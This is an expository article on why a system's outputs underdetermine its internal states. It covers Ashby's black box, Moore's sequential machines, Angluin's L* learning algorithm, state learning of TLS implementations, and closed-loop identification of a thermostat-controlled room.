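# Why a system's outputs do not fix its internal states, and what choosing its inputs can reveal

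## States, outputs and the difference between watching and intervening

An observer who sees only a system's outputs often cannot determine its internal state, because different states can produce the same output. Control engineers call this a failure of observability, and statisticians call it a failure of identifiability. Geophysicists, who use measurements at the Earth's surface to study its interior, speak of inverse problems.

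W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes the problem of the Black Box, in which an engineer must deduce the contents of a sealed box. He may apply any voltage or shock he likes to its input terminals and read what he can at its output terminals. Ashby mentions a literal case in which someone had to decide whether to repair or scrap a defective bomb-sight that was secret and sealed, without opening it.

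A simple example is a drinks machine that sells cans at two coins each and has no display. Its state is the number of coins it has counted towards the next can, 0 or 1. In general, a system's state is the internal condition that, together with future inputs, determines its future outputs or their probabilities. The input is what reaches the system from outside, here a coin or no coin. The mechanism is the rule, wiring or parameters that turn inputs and states into new states and outputs. This machine's mechanism counts coins, releases a can at the second and returns the count to zero. The output map is the function from the state, and sometimes the input, to what an observer can see. It is written y = h(x, u), where x is the state, u is the input and y is the output.

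A vending machine looks the same to someone walking past whether its coin count is 0 or 1. A map is non-invertible if it sends two or more different things to the same value. While no coin goes in, the map from count to output is non-invertible because both counts give "nothing happens". Inserting one coin distinguishes them, since a can drops only if the count was 1.

What belongs in the state is not always obvious. Ashby takes a pendulum 40 cm long, draws it 30° to one side, lets go and records its position every quarter-second: 30°, then 10°, then 24° on the other side. When he instead releases it from 10°, it is at 3° on the same side a quarter-second later. The next positions differ because the pendulum was moving when it passed through 10° the first time but started there at rest the second time. The state must therefore include angular velocity as well as position, which together determine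 what the pendulum does next. For some systems the state fixes only probabilities. Ashby gives the example of a roulette wheel, where nobody can predict the next colour but the chance of red stays at about a half.

### Why more computing power does not help

Suppose two states x and x′ give the same reading, h(x) = h(x′). Anything the observer calculates from the reading is a function g of it, so g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)). A faster computer or a better statistical method changes only g, so it cannot distinguish the two states either. If the method uses random numbers, its answers have the same probabilities for both states.

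A reading can be the whole history of a display rather than a single number, but an observer still cannot tell apart two states that produce the same history. Ashby calls a dated record of inputs and outputs a "protocol", and concludes that re-coding the protocol yields everything an experimenter can know about a Black Box with given inputs and outputs.

A further kind of measurement adds a new output map, which may be invertible where the old one was not, depending on the physics. Belot's *Down to Earth Underdetermination* compares three ways of studying the Earth's interior from its surface, assuming complete data in each case. Neutrino beams weaken according to the density of the matter they cross, and complete data on those losses would fix the density everywhere. Travel times of earthquake waves would fix the interior for some structures the Earth might have but not for others. Gravity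 data would never fix it, because any given field outside the planet is compatible with a vast family of interiors, some of them dramatically different. For example, a hollow shell and a solid ball of the same mass and radius, each with its mass spread evenly, pull equally on everything outside them.

Probability does not offer a way round. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two states after a reading y as

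P(x | y) / P(x′ | y) = [P(y | x) / P(y | x′)] × [P(x) / P(x′)].

If both states produce y with the same probability, the middle factor is 1 and the odds don't change. An analyst who starts out thinking the simpler state is four times as likely as the other will still have odds of four to one after one such reading or a million. She may have good reasons for preferring the simpler state, but that ratio comes from her prior, the probabilities she assigned before seeing the data.

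Observers can easily miss that the data leave the internal state undetermined, because the calculation still returns an answer. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) points out that a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1) always yields well-defined probabilities afterwards, even in such cases. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that non-identifiability does not automatically rule out learning about a parameter. Suppose a box displays the sum of two hidden digits, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and the display reads 5. The observer learns that the first digit is at most 5, but six pairs remain possible, from (0, 5) to (5, 0), all still equally likely.

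The odds can also drift when each candidate is a family of models. In *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*, Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026) studied how to tell which of two correlated quantities drives the other when the strength of the effect and the noise levels are unknown. Every setting of those unknowns under one direction has a twin under the other that gives observational data exactly the same probabilities. As observations accumulate, the odds between the directions move for a while, then settle at the prior odds between the true setting and its twin. These odds may favor one direction, but an observer cannot tell from them which direction is true without already knowing the true setting. Once the data included experiments that force one quantity to a chosen value, the probability of the true direction approached 1 exponentially fast.

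### A box with two numbers

Simple algebra shows how choosing an input can reveal internal states that watching alone cannot. A box holds two fixed numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has a dial that sets u and a display that shows y = x₁ + u·x₂. The experimenter knows this rule but not the two numbers.

With the dial at 1, the display reads 5, so x₁ + x₂ = 5. The pair (2, 3) satisfies this equation, and so do (4, 1), (0, 5), (−10, 15) and infinitely many others. Reading the display again with the dial still at 1 gives no new information. With the dial at 2, the display reads 8, so x₁ + 2x₂ = 8. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives x₂ = 3, and so x₁ = 2. If the pair had been (4, 1), the display would have read 6.

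If we change the rule to y = u·(x₁ + x₂), we get what we will call the sum box. With the dial at 1 it reads 5, at 2 it reads 10, and at 100 it reads 500. Every setting gives the same equation, x₁ + x₂ = 5, multiplied by u. The pairs (2, 3) and (4, 1) give the same output at every setting, so turning the dial cannot separate them. An input helps only if the remaining candidates give different outputs for it.

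Definitions in control theory are based on this condition. Sontag, Biswas and Cowan (2022), in *An observability result related to active sensing*, call two states distinguishable if some input makes their outputs differ at some time, and call a system observable if every pair of different states is distinguishable. They apply the idea to a weakly electric fish, *Eigenmannia virescens*, which keeps its place inside a moving refuge. The fish also makes quick back-and-forth movements that do not seem to help it keep its place, and it makes more of them in the dark.

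In Sontag and colleagues' model, the fish has a position x and a velocity z, it chooses a swimming effort u, and its sensor responds only to change. The sensor reading is y = γ(x)·z, where γ(x) is how steeply the sensed surroundings vary at x. A fish at rest has z = 0, so its sensor reads 0 wherever it is. Once it moves, the reading depends on position. They prove, for smoothly varying surroundings, that the system is observable exactly when γ does not repeat itself. If γ repeats at a distance T, two fish that start at rest T apart and make the same efforts will have the same velocity at every moment. They therefore stay T apart and meet the same values of γ, so their sensors give identical readings. When γ does not repeat, the theorem guarantees that a separating input exists, but which inputs separate states well remains, in their words, "an open question".

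*Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries* (2015) notes that in a linear system, if any input can separate two starting states, every input can. The output is the sum of a contribution from the starting state and a contribution from the input. The input's contribution is the same for both states, so it cancels when an experimenter compares them. In a nonlinear system, two states may produce the same output under some inputs and different outputs under others, and finding an input that separates them can take work. The cancellation in linear systems applies to states of a known mechanism, and when the mechanism is unknown, the input matters even in a linear system. For example, an amplifier with no input signal outputs zero whatever its gain, so its output cannot reveal an unknown gain.

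According to *Exponential stabilizability and observability at the target imply semiglobal exponential stabilizability* (2024), the mathematician Héctor Sussmann defined a universal input as one that separates every pair of states that some input can separate. For the box with y = x₁ + u·x₂, turning the dial to 1 and then to 2 is universal. For the sum box, a single reading at 1 is also universal, but it recovers only the sum.

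Under all these definitions, any difference in output makes two states distinguishable, even an infinitesimal one, as *Data-Driven Observability Analysis for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2023) notes. For noisy systems, the difference is between probability distributions of outputs, and detecting a tiny difference may take a very long record.

### What to recover, and how far to reach in

A person studying the drinks machine might want to know its present state, which is the current coin count. She might want to know its mechanism, which consists of the rule it follows and the parts that carry out the rule. Or she might only want to know its range of behaviour, meaning what it would do under every possible sequence of coins. She could work out the range of behaviour from the mechanism, but not the present count. Different mechanisms can produce the same range of behaviour, since a ratchet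 and a microchip can count coins equally well.

Not knowing a system's state can also make it hard to tell what its mechanism is. Suppose one vending machine charges three coins and has already counted one, while another charges two and has counted none. Both release nothing after the next coin and a can after the one after that. Their outputs first differ at the fourth coin, when only the two-coin machine releases a can.

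A system's range of behaviour is hard to establish because a finite series of tests leaves most inputs untried. The experimenter could work out x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 from the readings 5 and 8, taken at u = 1 and u = 2, only because the form of the rule was already known. Without that knowledge, y = 2 + 3u and y = 2 + 3u + (u − 1)(u − 2) both fit the readings, but at u = 3 the first gives 11 and the second gives 13.

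How much an observer can recover also depends on her access to the system. The weakest form of access is passive observation, which means recording the system under whatever inputs it happens to receive. Input intervention is stronger, because the experimenter chooses the inputs independently of the system's state and records the response. Suppose a device inside the box with y = x₁ + u·x₂ turns the dial so as to keep the display at 5. With (2, 3) inside, the dial stays at 1, so an observer gets the same equation, x₁ + x₂ = 5, however long she watches. An experimenter who turns the dial to 2 gets a second equation, x₁ + 2x₂ = 8, from one reading. If the dial had instead varied by chance, passive observation would have worked as well as intervention.

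Even an experimenter who chooses the inputs may be unable to return a system to some states. Ashby prints a record of seventeen steps from a box with two inputs, α and β, and four outputs, f, g, h and j. In the record, each combination of input and output is always followed by the same output, so the experimenter can make a table showing which output follows each combination. The only missing entry is for output g under input β. No recorded transition leads back to g, so if the table is right, no later choice of inputs will fill the gap.

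The third grade is internal intervention, which means setting or replacing a variable inside the system and recording what follows. It can reveal internal states that no choice of inputs can. If an experimenter opens the sum box and sets x₂ to 0 while leaving the dial at 1, the display drops from 5 to 2, so x₁ is 2 and x₂ was 3. The experimenter has to know which part holds x₂ and that setting it does not otherwise alter the box.

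Something is identifiable if unlimited data of a stated kind, under stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. From dial readings, both numbers are identifiable in the box with y = x₁ + u·x₂, but only their sum is identifiable in the sum box. Often the data determine something up to a symmetry, meaning except for changes that no experiment of the stated kind can detect. In the sum box, adding any amount to x₁ and subtracting the same amount from x₂ is undetectable. In a box with the rule y = (u + x₁)·(u + x₂), only swapping the two numbers is undetectable. If its readings at u = 0 and u = 1 are 6 and 12, the numbers must be 2 and 3, but the readings don't show which is x₁. This ambiguity doesn't matter if the labels are arbitrary, but the ambiguity in the sum box may hide what the experimenter wanted to know.

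### Underdetermination in the philosophy of science

Philosophers have long debated a broader version of the problem, the underdetermination of theory by evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. She cannot have bought six oranges, but the total does not show whether she bought one or two. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, only together with assumptions about instruments and surroundings, so a failed prediction does not show which hypothesis or assumption is wrong. W. V. O. Quine extended the point in the 1950s from physics to all knowledge. A separate claim is that the same evidence may confirm several rival theories well. The standard example is Newton's mechanics, which makes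 the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. One reply is to drop the claim about absolute velocity and accept the theory only up to a symmetry.

People disagree about how far such cases extend, partly because nobody can list all the possible theories. Belot doubts that a "space of all possible theories" is even coherent. The question about boxes, fish and planets is narrower because we specify the class of candidates and the permitted experiments in advance. We can then use proof to determine whether two candidates agree in all of those experiments. The same question applies to Moore's four-state machine and to graphs of cause and effect.

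The assumptions behind these results can be wrong even when they are stated explicitly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected that two theories which agree on everything observable today may become distinguishable when instruments improve. The same objection applies to a proof of indistinguishability, because it covers only the experiments it names, and the proof for the sum box did not include opening the box. Duhem's point also applies, since the answer x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 depends on the assumption that the display follows y = x₁ + u·x₂. Teru Miyake's *Underdetermination, Black Boxes, and Measurement* (2013) treats justifying such assumptions as the main philosophical problem of measuring what is inside a black box.

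## Moore's four-state machine and the learning of unknown machines

Edward F. Moore, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* in 1956, the same year as Ashby's book. He used gedanken-experiments, or thought experiments, to study what an experimenter can learn about a machine with finitely many states by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. His examples include a secret device captured from an enemy in wartime and a psychiatrist, who learns about a patient mainly by talking and listening, whereas a brain surgeon would examine the brain directly.

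At each step, a Moore machine shows an output that depends only on its present state, and the experimenter gives it an input. The state and the input together determine the next state. The drinks machine is slightly different because whether a can drops depends on the coin as well as the count. This makes it a Mealy machine, and Moore's results carry over to it with small changes to the numbers.

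### Machine A

Moore's best-known example, machine A, has four states, two inputs and two outputs.

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 | q4 | q3 |
| q2 | 0 | q1 | q3 |
| q3 | 0 | q4 | q4 |
| q4 | 1 | q2 | q2 |

Suppose an experimenter has this table but does not know which state the machine is in. If the display shows 1, the state is q4. If it shows 0, the state could be q1, q2 or q3.

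She might give input 0 at every step. A machine that starts in q1 then goes to q4, q2, q1, q4 and so on, and its display shows 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. A machine that starts in q3 also shows 0 and then goes to q4, so its display shows the same sequence, and she can't tell the two starting states apart however long she continues with input 0.

A first input of 1 separates q1 from q3, because q1 goes to q3, which shows 0, and q3 goes to q4, which shows 1. But the same input also sends q2 to q3. Machines that started in q1 and q2 have then shown the same outputs and are in the same state, so no later input can reveal which one started in q1 and which in q2.

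Every pair of states in machine A is distinguishable. For example, an input of 0 separates q2 from both q1 and q3. Yet no experiment on one copy always reveals the starting state. An experimenter who starts with 0 cannot tell q1 from q3, and one who starts with 1 cannot tell q1 from q2. Choosing later inputs based on earlier outputs does not help, because q1, q2 and q3 all show 0 when the experimenter chooses the first input. In Sussmann's terms, machine A has no universal input.

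Moore compared this result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since using a test to answer one question about the starting state destroys the evidence needed to answer another. The comparison is loose, because a second copy of machine A in the same starting state would let the experimenter answer both. The experimenter gives 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. The displays then show 1 and 0 if both copies started in q1, 0 and 0 if they started in q2, and 1 and 1 if they started in q3. A reset button that returns a single machine to its unknown starting state would work equally well.

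The machine's state at the end of an experiment is easier to find than its starting state. If the machine first displays 0 and the experimenter gives it input 0, a display of 1 means it is now in q4, having come from either q1 or q3. A display of 0 means it was in q2 and is now in q1. In either case she can predict how it will respond to any further inputs, though she may never learn where it started.

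### Equivalent states and the smallest machine

Some machines have states that no experiment can distinguish, even with many copies of the machine. One example is a counter with four positions, numbered 0 to 3, and one button. Each press moves it to the next position, and from 3 it returns to 0. A lamp is on in positions 1 and 3. Whether the counter starts at 0 or 2, the lamp is off at first and then alternates between on and off for as long as anyone presses the button.

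We can find all such pairs by splitting the states into classes. We start by putting states with the same output together. If some input sends two states in one class to different classes, we split their class to separate them. We repeat this until no class splits.

In machine A, the first split gives {q4} and {q1, q2, q3}. Input 0 sends q1 and q3 to q4 but keeps q2 in the larger class, so q2 separates from the other two. Input 1 sends q3 but not q1 to q4, so those two also separate, and every state is then in its own class. In the counter, the first split gives {0, 2} and {1, 3}. A press sends both members of each class into the other class, so the splitting stops.

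Two states that are still in the same class when the splitting stops are indistinguishable. They have the same output, and any input sends them to states that also share a class, so their outputs will match for any sequence of inputs. Replacing each class with a single state therefore gives a smaller machine with the same behaviour, as when the four-position counter becomes a two-position one.

Moore proved that this smallest machine is unique, apart from the names of its states, if the original is strongly connected, meaning that some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other. Moore's model of a captured bomb is not strongly connected, because no input leads out of its "exploded" state. An experimenter who sets the bomb off therefore learns nothing about the states she had not yet visited.

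The proof of uniqueness pairs up the states of two machines. Suppose that S and T are both strongly connected, that neither contains two indistinguishable states, and that no experiment can distinguish S from T. Take a state s of S and a state t of T that give the same outputs under every sequence of inputs, and call them partners. If we give both machines the same input, their new states must also be partners, because any sequence that separated the new states would also separate s from t once we put the first input in front of it. Since inputs can take S from s to any of its states, every state of S has a partner in T, and by the same argument every state of T has one in S. No state has two partners, because those two would be indistinguishable. The machines therefore have the same number of states and the same table, apart from the names of the states.

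Computer scientists still use Moore's splitting procedure. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* points out that we can easily check whether two machines behave the same way by reducing each to its smallest form and comparing the results.

An experimenter working from outside can therefore hope to recover only the smallest machine with the same behavior. She would have to open the case to find out whether the counter has two, four or two hundred positions.

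### How long the experiments take

Moore also worked out how many steps an experimenter needs when she has the machine's table. In each step she reads one output and gives one input.

If a machine has n states, n − 1 steps are enough to separate any two that are distinguishable. Reading one output splits the states into at least two classes, since a machine with the same output in every state would have no distinguishable states. Each further step corresponds to another round of splitting. A round that splits anything adds at least one class, and once a round splits nothing, no later round will. There can be at most n classes, so the splitting ends within n − 1 steps.

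Some machines need all of these steps. One example is a ring of five positions, with a button that moves the machine to the next position and a lamp that is on only in position 5. If the machine starts in position 2, the lamp turns on at the fourth reading. Until then, the readings are the same as if it had started in position 1.

Finding the final state takes longer, because the experimenter may have to separate many pairs of states. Moore proved that if every pair is distinguishable, n(n − 1)/2 steps are enough for a machine with n states. The experimenter keeps a list of the states the machine might now be in, which at first contains all n. She picks two states on the list and gives a sequence of inputs that separates them. The outputs rule out at least one candidate, and she uses the table to work out where the others have moved. If two candidates have moved to the same state, the list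 gets shorter again. After at most n − 1 rounds, only one candidate remains.

If each round took n − 1 steps, the total would be (n − 1)². Moore's bound is lower because long lists are quick to shorten. After j steps of splitting there are at least j + 1 classes, so no class has more than n − j states. A list of k candidates cannot all fit in one class once n − j is less than k, which happens at j = n − k + 1. With n candidates, then, one step separates some pair on the list. With n − 1 candidates two steps do, and the last two candidates may need n − 1. Adding these up gives

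1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2.

For a machine with four states, Moore's bound is six steps, though machine A needs only two. Moore asked whether anyone could improve the bound. Anatolii Karatsuba, then a student in Moscow, settled the question in a three-page paper, *Solution to a problem in the theory of finite automatons* (Karatsuba, 1960). He proved that (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + 1 steps always suffice for a machine with n states, and that some machines need that many. This is n − 2 fewer than Moore's bound, so for four states the bound falls from six steps to four. We can get this saving by letting the last reading of each round serve as the first reading of the next.

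### When the table is unknown

These bounds apply when the experimenter knows the mechanism and is looking only for the state. If she knows nothing about the mechanism, no finite experiment can identify it. Moore proved this by constructing a second machine that would give the same results. Suppose she has experimented on any number of copies of a machine S, giving no copy more than k inputs. The second machine behaves like S but also counts its inputs, and it changes its outputs once the count passes k. One more input would show the difference. The second machine has roughly k times as many states as S, but it is still finite.

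The experimenter can make progress if she knows a limit on the number of states. Suppose that two machines have at most n states each. We can treat them as a single machine with at most 2n states and two disconnected parts. The class-counting argument then shows that if a state of one machine is distinguishable from a state of the other, some input sequence of at most 2n − 1 steps separates them. A machine that can be told apart from an n-state machine only by a longer sequence must therefore have more than n states.

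Even so, the experimenter may have to try an enormous number of sequences. Moore's example is a combination lock with m keys and n states. In each state, one key is correct and moves the lock to the next state, while any other key sends it back to the start. Only the last state outputs 1. The experimenter knows all this but not the combination, which is a sequence of n − 1 keys.

There are m^(n−1) combinations, and the lock cannot open until she has pressed the right one without interruption. A series of L presses contains L − n + 2 runs of n − 1 consecutive keys, so to be sure of opening the lock she needs at least m^(n−1) + n − 2 presses. With ten keys and five states, that is 10,003 presses. With ten keys and eleven states, it is more than ten billion, which would take over 300 years at one press a second. The outputs cannot help her choose the next key, because they are all 0 until the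 lock opens.

The difficulty comes entirely from not knowing the table. With it, she could open the eleven-state lock in ten presses. In a 2017 review of the field, Frits Vaandrager credits Moore with an exponential method for learning unknown machines and with the proof that the problem is inherently exponential. D'Souza (2020) reproduces parts of the review in the lecture slides *Model Learning*.

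### Angluin's algorithm

Three decades later, the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that the work need not grow exponentially if the experimenter can ask a second kind of question. *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) describes a learner and a teacher who knows the machine. In a membership query, the learner names a sequence of inputs and the teacher tells her the output that follows. With a real machine, she can find the output herself by resetting it and entering the sequence. In an equivalence query, she proposes a complete machine, and the teacher either confirms that it behaves like the true one or gives a counterexample, a sequence on which the two differ. Angluin called her method L*.

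Suppose a learner has a box with two buttons, a and b, a lamp and a reset, but does not know how it works. Once someone has pressed a, the next press of b turns on the lamp, which stays on until someone resets the box. The machine has three states: nobody has pressed a yet, somebody has pressed a but not yet b after it, and the lamp is on.

She starts by looking at the lamp after a reset, after a reset followed by a, and after a reset followed by b. It is off each time. The simplest machine that fits has one state and a lamp that never comes on, so she proposes that. The teacher replies with the counterexample ab.

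The learner now has three sequences that might lead to different states: the empty sequence, a, and ab. She tries each of them followed by one more button and finds that the lamp is off after b and aa, and on after aba and abb. The lamp is off after both the empty sequence and a, but if she then presses b, it stays off after the empty sequence and comes on after a, so the two sequences must lead to different states. She therefore adds a test to her table, which records whether the lamp is on after one further press of b.

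| Sequence entered after a reset | Lamp now | Lamp after one further b |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | off | off |
| a | off | on |
| ab | on | on |
| b | off | off |
| aa | off | on |
| aba | on | on |
| abb | on | on |

The first three rows are all different, so she needs three states. The other four rows give her the arrows between those states. The row for b matches the row for the empty sequence, so pressing b at the start leaves the box where it was. The row for aa matches the row for a, so a second a changes nothing, and the rows for aba and abb show that neither button turns the lamp off. She proposes this machine and the teacher says yes. She has tried eleven sequences and made two proposals.

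Angluin called this an observation table. The learner may propose a machine only when the table passes two checks, which *Learning Automata* (2024) gives in pseudo-code. The table is closed if extending any state sequence by one input gives a row that already appears among the state sequences, so that every arrow in the machine leads to a state. It is consistent if any two state sequences with the same row still have matching rows after the same input is added to both. In the example, the table was inconsistent before the learner added the second column.

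The columns separate states as Moore's splitting of classes does, but the learner finds the splits by experiment. If two sequences lead to the same state, every continuation must give the same result after both. Researchers have since used this fact to test the street map implied by a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models.

L* never produces more states than necessary, because two sequences with different rows lead to different states of the machine. Each counterexample forces the learner to add at least one state, so she makes at most n proposals for a machine whose smallest form has n states. D'Souza works through a four-state machine that tracks whether it has received an even or odd number of a's and of b's. The learner first proposes two states, then three after the counterexample bb, and four after abb.

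The table also stays small. According to D'Souza, for a fixed number of different inputs, its size grows no faster than m²n² + mn³, where m is the length of the longest counterexample. This bound is polynomial in n and m, whereas the number of presses needed for Moore's lock is exponential in n. Later algorithms need fewer queries.

### What the teacher contributes

L* learns the combination lock quickly only because the teacher reveals the combination. The learner tries a few keys, sees only 0 and proposes a machine that always shows 0. The only counterexamples are sequences that open the lock, so the teacher has to give her one. For the lock with ten keys and five states, she can then work out the rest of the table with about two hundred tests. The equivalence query replaces a search that would have taken thousands of presses.

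The learner needs both kinds of query to learn in polynomial time. Learning with membership queries alone can take exponentially many steps, as the lock shows, and *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* reports a proof that equivalence queries alone are not enough either.

Nobody can answer an equivalence query exactly without knowing the machine, but the learner can test its proposed machine on random sequences instead. Angluin (1988) compares the two methods in *Queries and Concept Learning*. If the proposed machine is wrong on at least 1 per cent of the sequences that the sampling produces, the chance that 300 of them all miss the error is at most 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 per cent. Passing the test therefore supports a claim that the proposal is mostly right for sequences of that kind. The test can easily miss a rarer error, such as one that appears only when a lock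 opens. On the five-state lock, 300 random four-key sequences will all fail to open it about 97 per cent of the time.

Another substitute is a limit on the number of states. If the learner assumes that the true machine has at most a few more states than her proposal, a finite set of tests can confirm or refute the proposal. Each extra state she allows multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of inputs.

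A learner who cannot choose any inputs is worse off, because she has only a record of some sequences and the outputs that followed. In 1978 E. Mark Gold proved that finding the smallest machine that fits such a record is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. The learner has to decide which recorded sequences lead to the same state. With L*, she could try the continuation she needs to decide this, but the record often lacks it, so she has to guess, and each guess restricts the others.

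An experimenter might give up on finding the smallest machine and try only to predict outputs. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved, in work first published in 1989, that this can be hard too, assuming that the RSA encryption system is secure. Suppose a method could look at randomly drawn input sequences with their outputs and then predict new outputs even slightly better than guessing, for every finite-state machine and every way of drawing the sequences. Someone could use that method to break RSA. The proof holds whatever form the method's predictions take.

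In both of these results, the record may contain enough information to determine the machine, and the obstacle is the computation needed to extract it. Both concern the worst case, but researchers do learn useful machines from recorded data. For example, one group used the traffic of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to infer the state machine of its protocol.

### Bank cards and secure connections

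Programs that exchange messages often behave like Mealy machines with a modest number of states, so engineers can run L* or one of its successors on them without reading their code. The engineers need a list of messages to send, a way to reset the program, and software that translates between the learner's symbols and real messages.

Vaandrager's review describes one group that learned models of the payment software on bank cards from Dutch, German, Swedish and British banks. Each card took between 855 and 1,696 queries, and the models had four to eight states. Only the Dutch cards shared a model, and the group found some peculiarities but no security problems. Another group built a Lego robot to press the keys of a card reader for internet banking. The model of the older reader had four states and revealed a security flaw, while the model of the newer one had three states and no flaw.

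Engineers at Philips had rewritten the software that starts up and shuts down an X-ray system and wanted to know whether the new version behaved like the old one. They learned a model of each version and compared the models. When the models differed on a sequence of inputs, the engineers ran that sequence on both programs to find out whether a model was wrong or the programs really differed. The comparison ignored how each program was written, which suited the engineers because they needed the same behaviour from different code.

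De Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, applied a version of L* to nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys and switch to encryption. Each side then sends a "Finished" message containing a keyed hash, a kind of checksum, of all the handshake messages, so that both can detect tampering. The learner acted as the client or the server and sent these messages in whatever order it needed.

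De Ruiter and Poll had no teacher to answer equivalence queries, so they used test sequences that would find any error as long as the real program had at most two more states than the proposed model. The table gives the results for some of the servers.

| Server software | States | Membership queries | Test sequences in place of equivalence queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | 1,370 | 5,613 | 45 min |
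| GnuTLS 3.3.12 | 7 | 456 | 1,347 | 9 min |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1j | 11 | 680 | 2,348 | 16 min |
| OpenSSL 1.0.2 | 7 | 350 | 902 | 6 min |
| RSA BSAFE for Java 6.1.1 | 6 | 392 | 517 | 18 min |
| RSA BSAFE for C 4.0.4 | 9 | 584 | 26,353 | 8 h 16 min |

Much of the difference in testing effort comes from what a program does after an error. Most programs close the connection, which is like Moore's exploded bomb because nothing sent afterwards has any effect. De Ruiter and Poll changed the testing method so that it did not extend sequences that had already closed the connection. For GnuTLS 3.3.12 with a larger set of messages, this cut the number of test sequences from 68,578 to 4,126. The change did not help with RSA BSAFE for C, which keeps the connection open at the end.

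De Ruiter and Poll found new security flaws in three of the nine implementations. The flaw in GnuTLS 3.3.8 involved a hidden difference in state. A client can send a "heartbeat" message to check that the connection is alive. If it did so during the handshake, the handshake continued as usual until the client sent its Finished message, and then the server reported an internal error. In the learned model, a heartbeat moved the server into a second set of states parallel to those of the normal handshake. They then read the code and found that the program stored the handshake messages to compute the hash, and that a heartbeat emptied the store. When they emptied the client's store at the same moment, the handshake succeeded, but the earlier messages were unprotected. An attacker might find that timing hard to achieve. The developers fixed the fault, and the model of version 3.3.12 does not have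 the extra states.

The flaw in Java's own TLS library was easier to exploit. The model had two routes to the exchange of data where there should have been one. On the second, the client omitted the message that announces the switch to encryption, and the server then accepted unencrypted data. An ordinary client never omits that message, so a record of normal traffic would not have shown the second route.

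OpenSSL 1.0.1j saved any heartbeats that arrived during the handshake and answered them all afterwards. The server's future output therefore depended on how many it had saved, and the learner kept finding new states. De Ruiter and Poll had to remove heartbeats from the list of inputs to get a finite model.

All of these experiments took place in a laboratory, where the experimenters controlled the program. Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, tried the same thing on live servers at 7,337 internet domains and obtained 1,304 models. Messages on the internet can arrive late, and one address may hide several servers with different software, so the same sequence of inputs can get different answers, which L* and its successors assume never happens. When a server contradicted an earlier answer, the learner repeated the sequence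 seven times and kept the most common response. To look for counterexamples, it generated 42,000 random sequences for every state of every proposed model. It could answer most of them from stored results.

Maehren and colleagues found two domains where an attacker could exploit how the server responds to badly padded encrypted messages, and eleven where one could bypass the check on the handshake messages. They confirmed suspected flaws by sending the servers more messages, because a learned model is only a hypothesis about the program.

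Moore's impostor is a practical concern. De Ruiter and Poll point out that their method would miss a deliberate backdoor that opens when someone sends a particular message 100 times. Such a backdoor needs about a hundred extra states to count the messages, but their tests allowed for only two.

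## A heated room under a thermostat

De Ruiter and Poll could send a program any message they liked. Engineers who study a heated building, a chemical plant or a ship often have less freedom to choose the input, because a controller already sets it in response to the output. An observer may then record every input and output for years without learning how the system works.

Take a room whose temperature we record at regular steps. T(k) is the difference between the actual and the desired temperature at step k, and u(k) is the heater's power above or below its usual level. The room follows

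T(k+1) = a·T(k) + b·u(k) + e(k),

where a is the share of a temperature difference that remains after one step, b is the warming from one unit of heating, and e(k) is noise, such as draughts and people coming and going. The thermostat follows the rule u(k) = −K·T(k), so a colder room gets more heat. The observer can see the state, T. She wants to know the mechanism, which here means a and b.

Putting the thermostat's rule into the first equation gives

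T(k+1) = (a − bK)·T(k) + e(k).

The records therefore determine only a − bK. If K = 1, this value is 0.4 for both an insulated room with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 and a draughty room with a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. Without noise, either room would go from 10 degrees too warm to 4 and then 1.6. With noise, any record of temperatures and heater settings is equally probable in both rooms, so more data only makes the estimate of 0.4 more precise. The difference between the rooms matters if the heater sticks at its usual level. Five steps later, a room that was 10 degrees too warm is 5.9 degrees too warm if it is insulated, but only 1.7 if it is draughty.

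Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give a general version of this example. In our notation, a + γK and b + γ fit the records as well as a and b do, for any number γ. They point out that knowing K does not help. The observer can read K from the records anyway, since u is always −K times T.

She could also go wrong by comparing temperature with heating directly. With K = 1, T divided by u is always −1, as if the heater cooled the room. This ratio is the inverse of the thermostat's rule, so she learns nothing about the room from it. Gustavsson and colleagues warn that methods based on correlations between input and output can fail in this way.

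### Separating the two rooms

An experimenter can add a signal d(k) to the heater, choosing its sign at each step by tossing a coin. The heater's power becomes u(k) = −K·T(k) + d(k), and the room follows

T(k+1) = (a − bK)·T(k) + b·d(k) + e(k).

The coin is independent of the temperature and the noise, so one unit of d raises the temperature one step later by b on average. This is 0.5 degrees in the insulated room and 0.3 in the draughty one. The record still gives a − b = 0.4, so a is 0.9 in the insulated room and 0.7 in the draughty one.

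Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees and the coin adds or removes 0.2 units of heating. After N steps the standard error of b is about 1/√N, so 400 steps reduce it to 0.05, a quarter of the difference between the rooms. In the insulated room, the probing raises the standard deviation of the temperature from 0.22 to 0.24 degrees. Doubling the heating change to 0.4 units gives the same standard error in 100 steps but raises the standard deviation of the temperature to 0.31 degrees.

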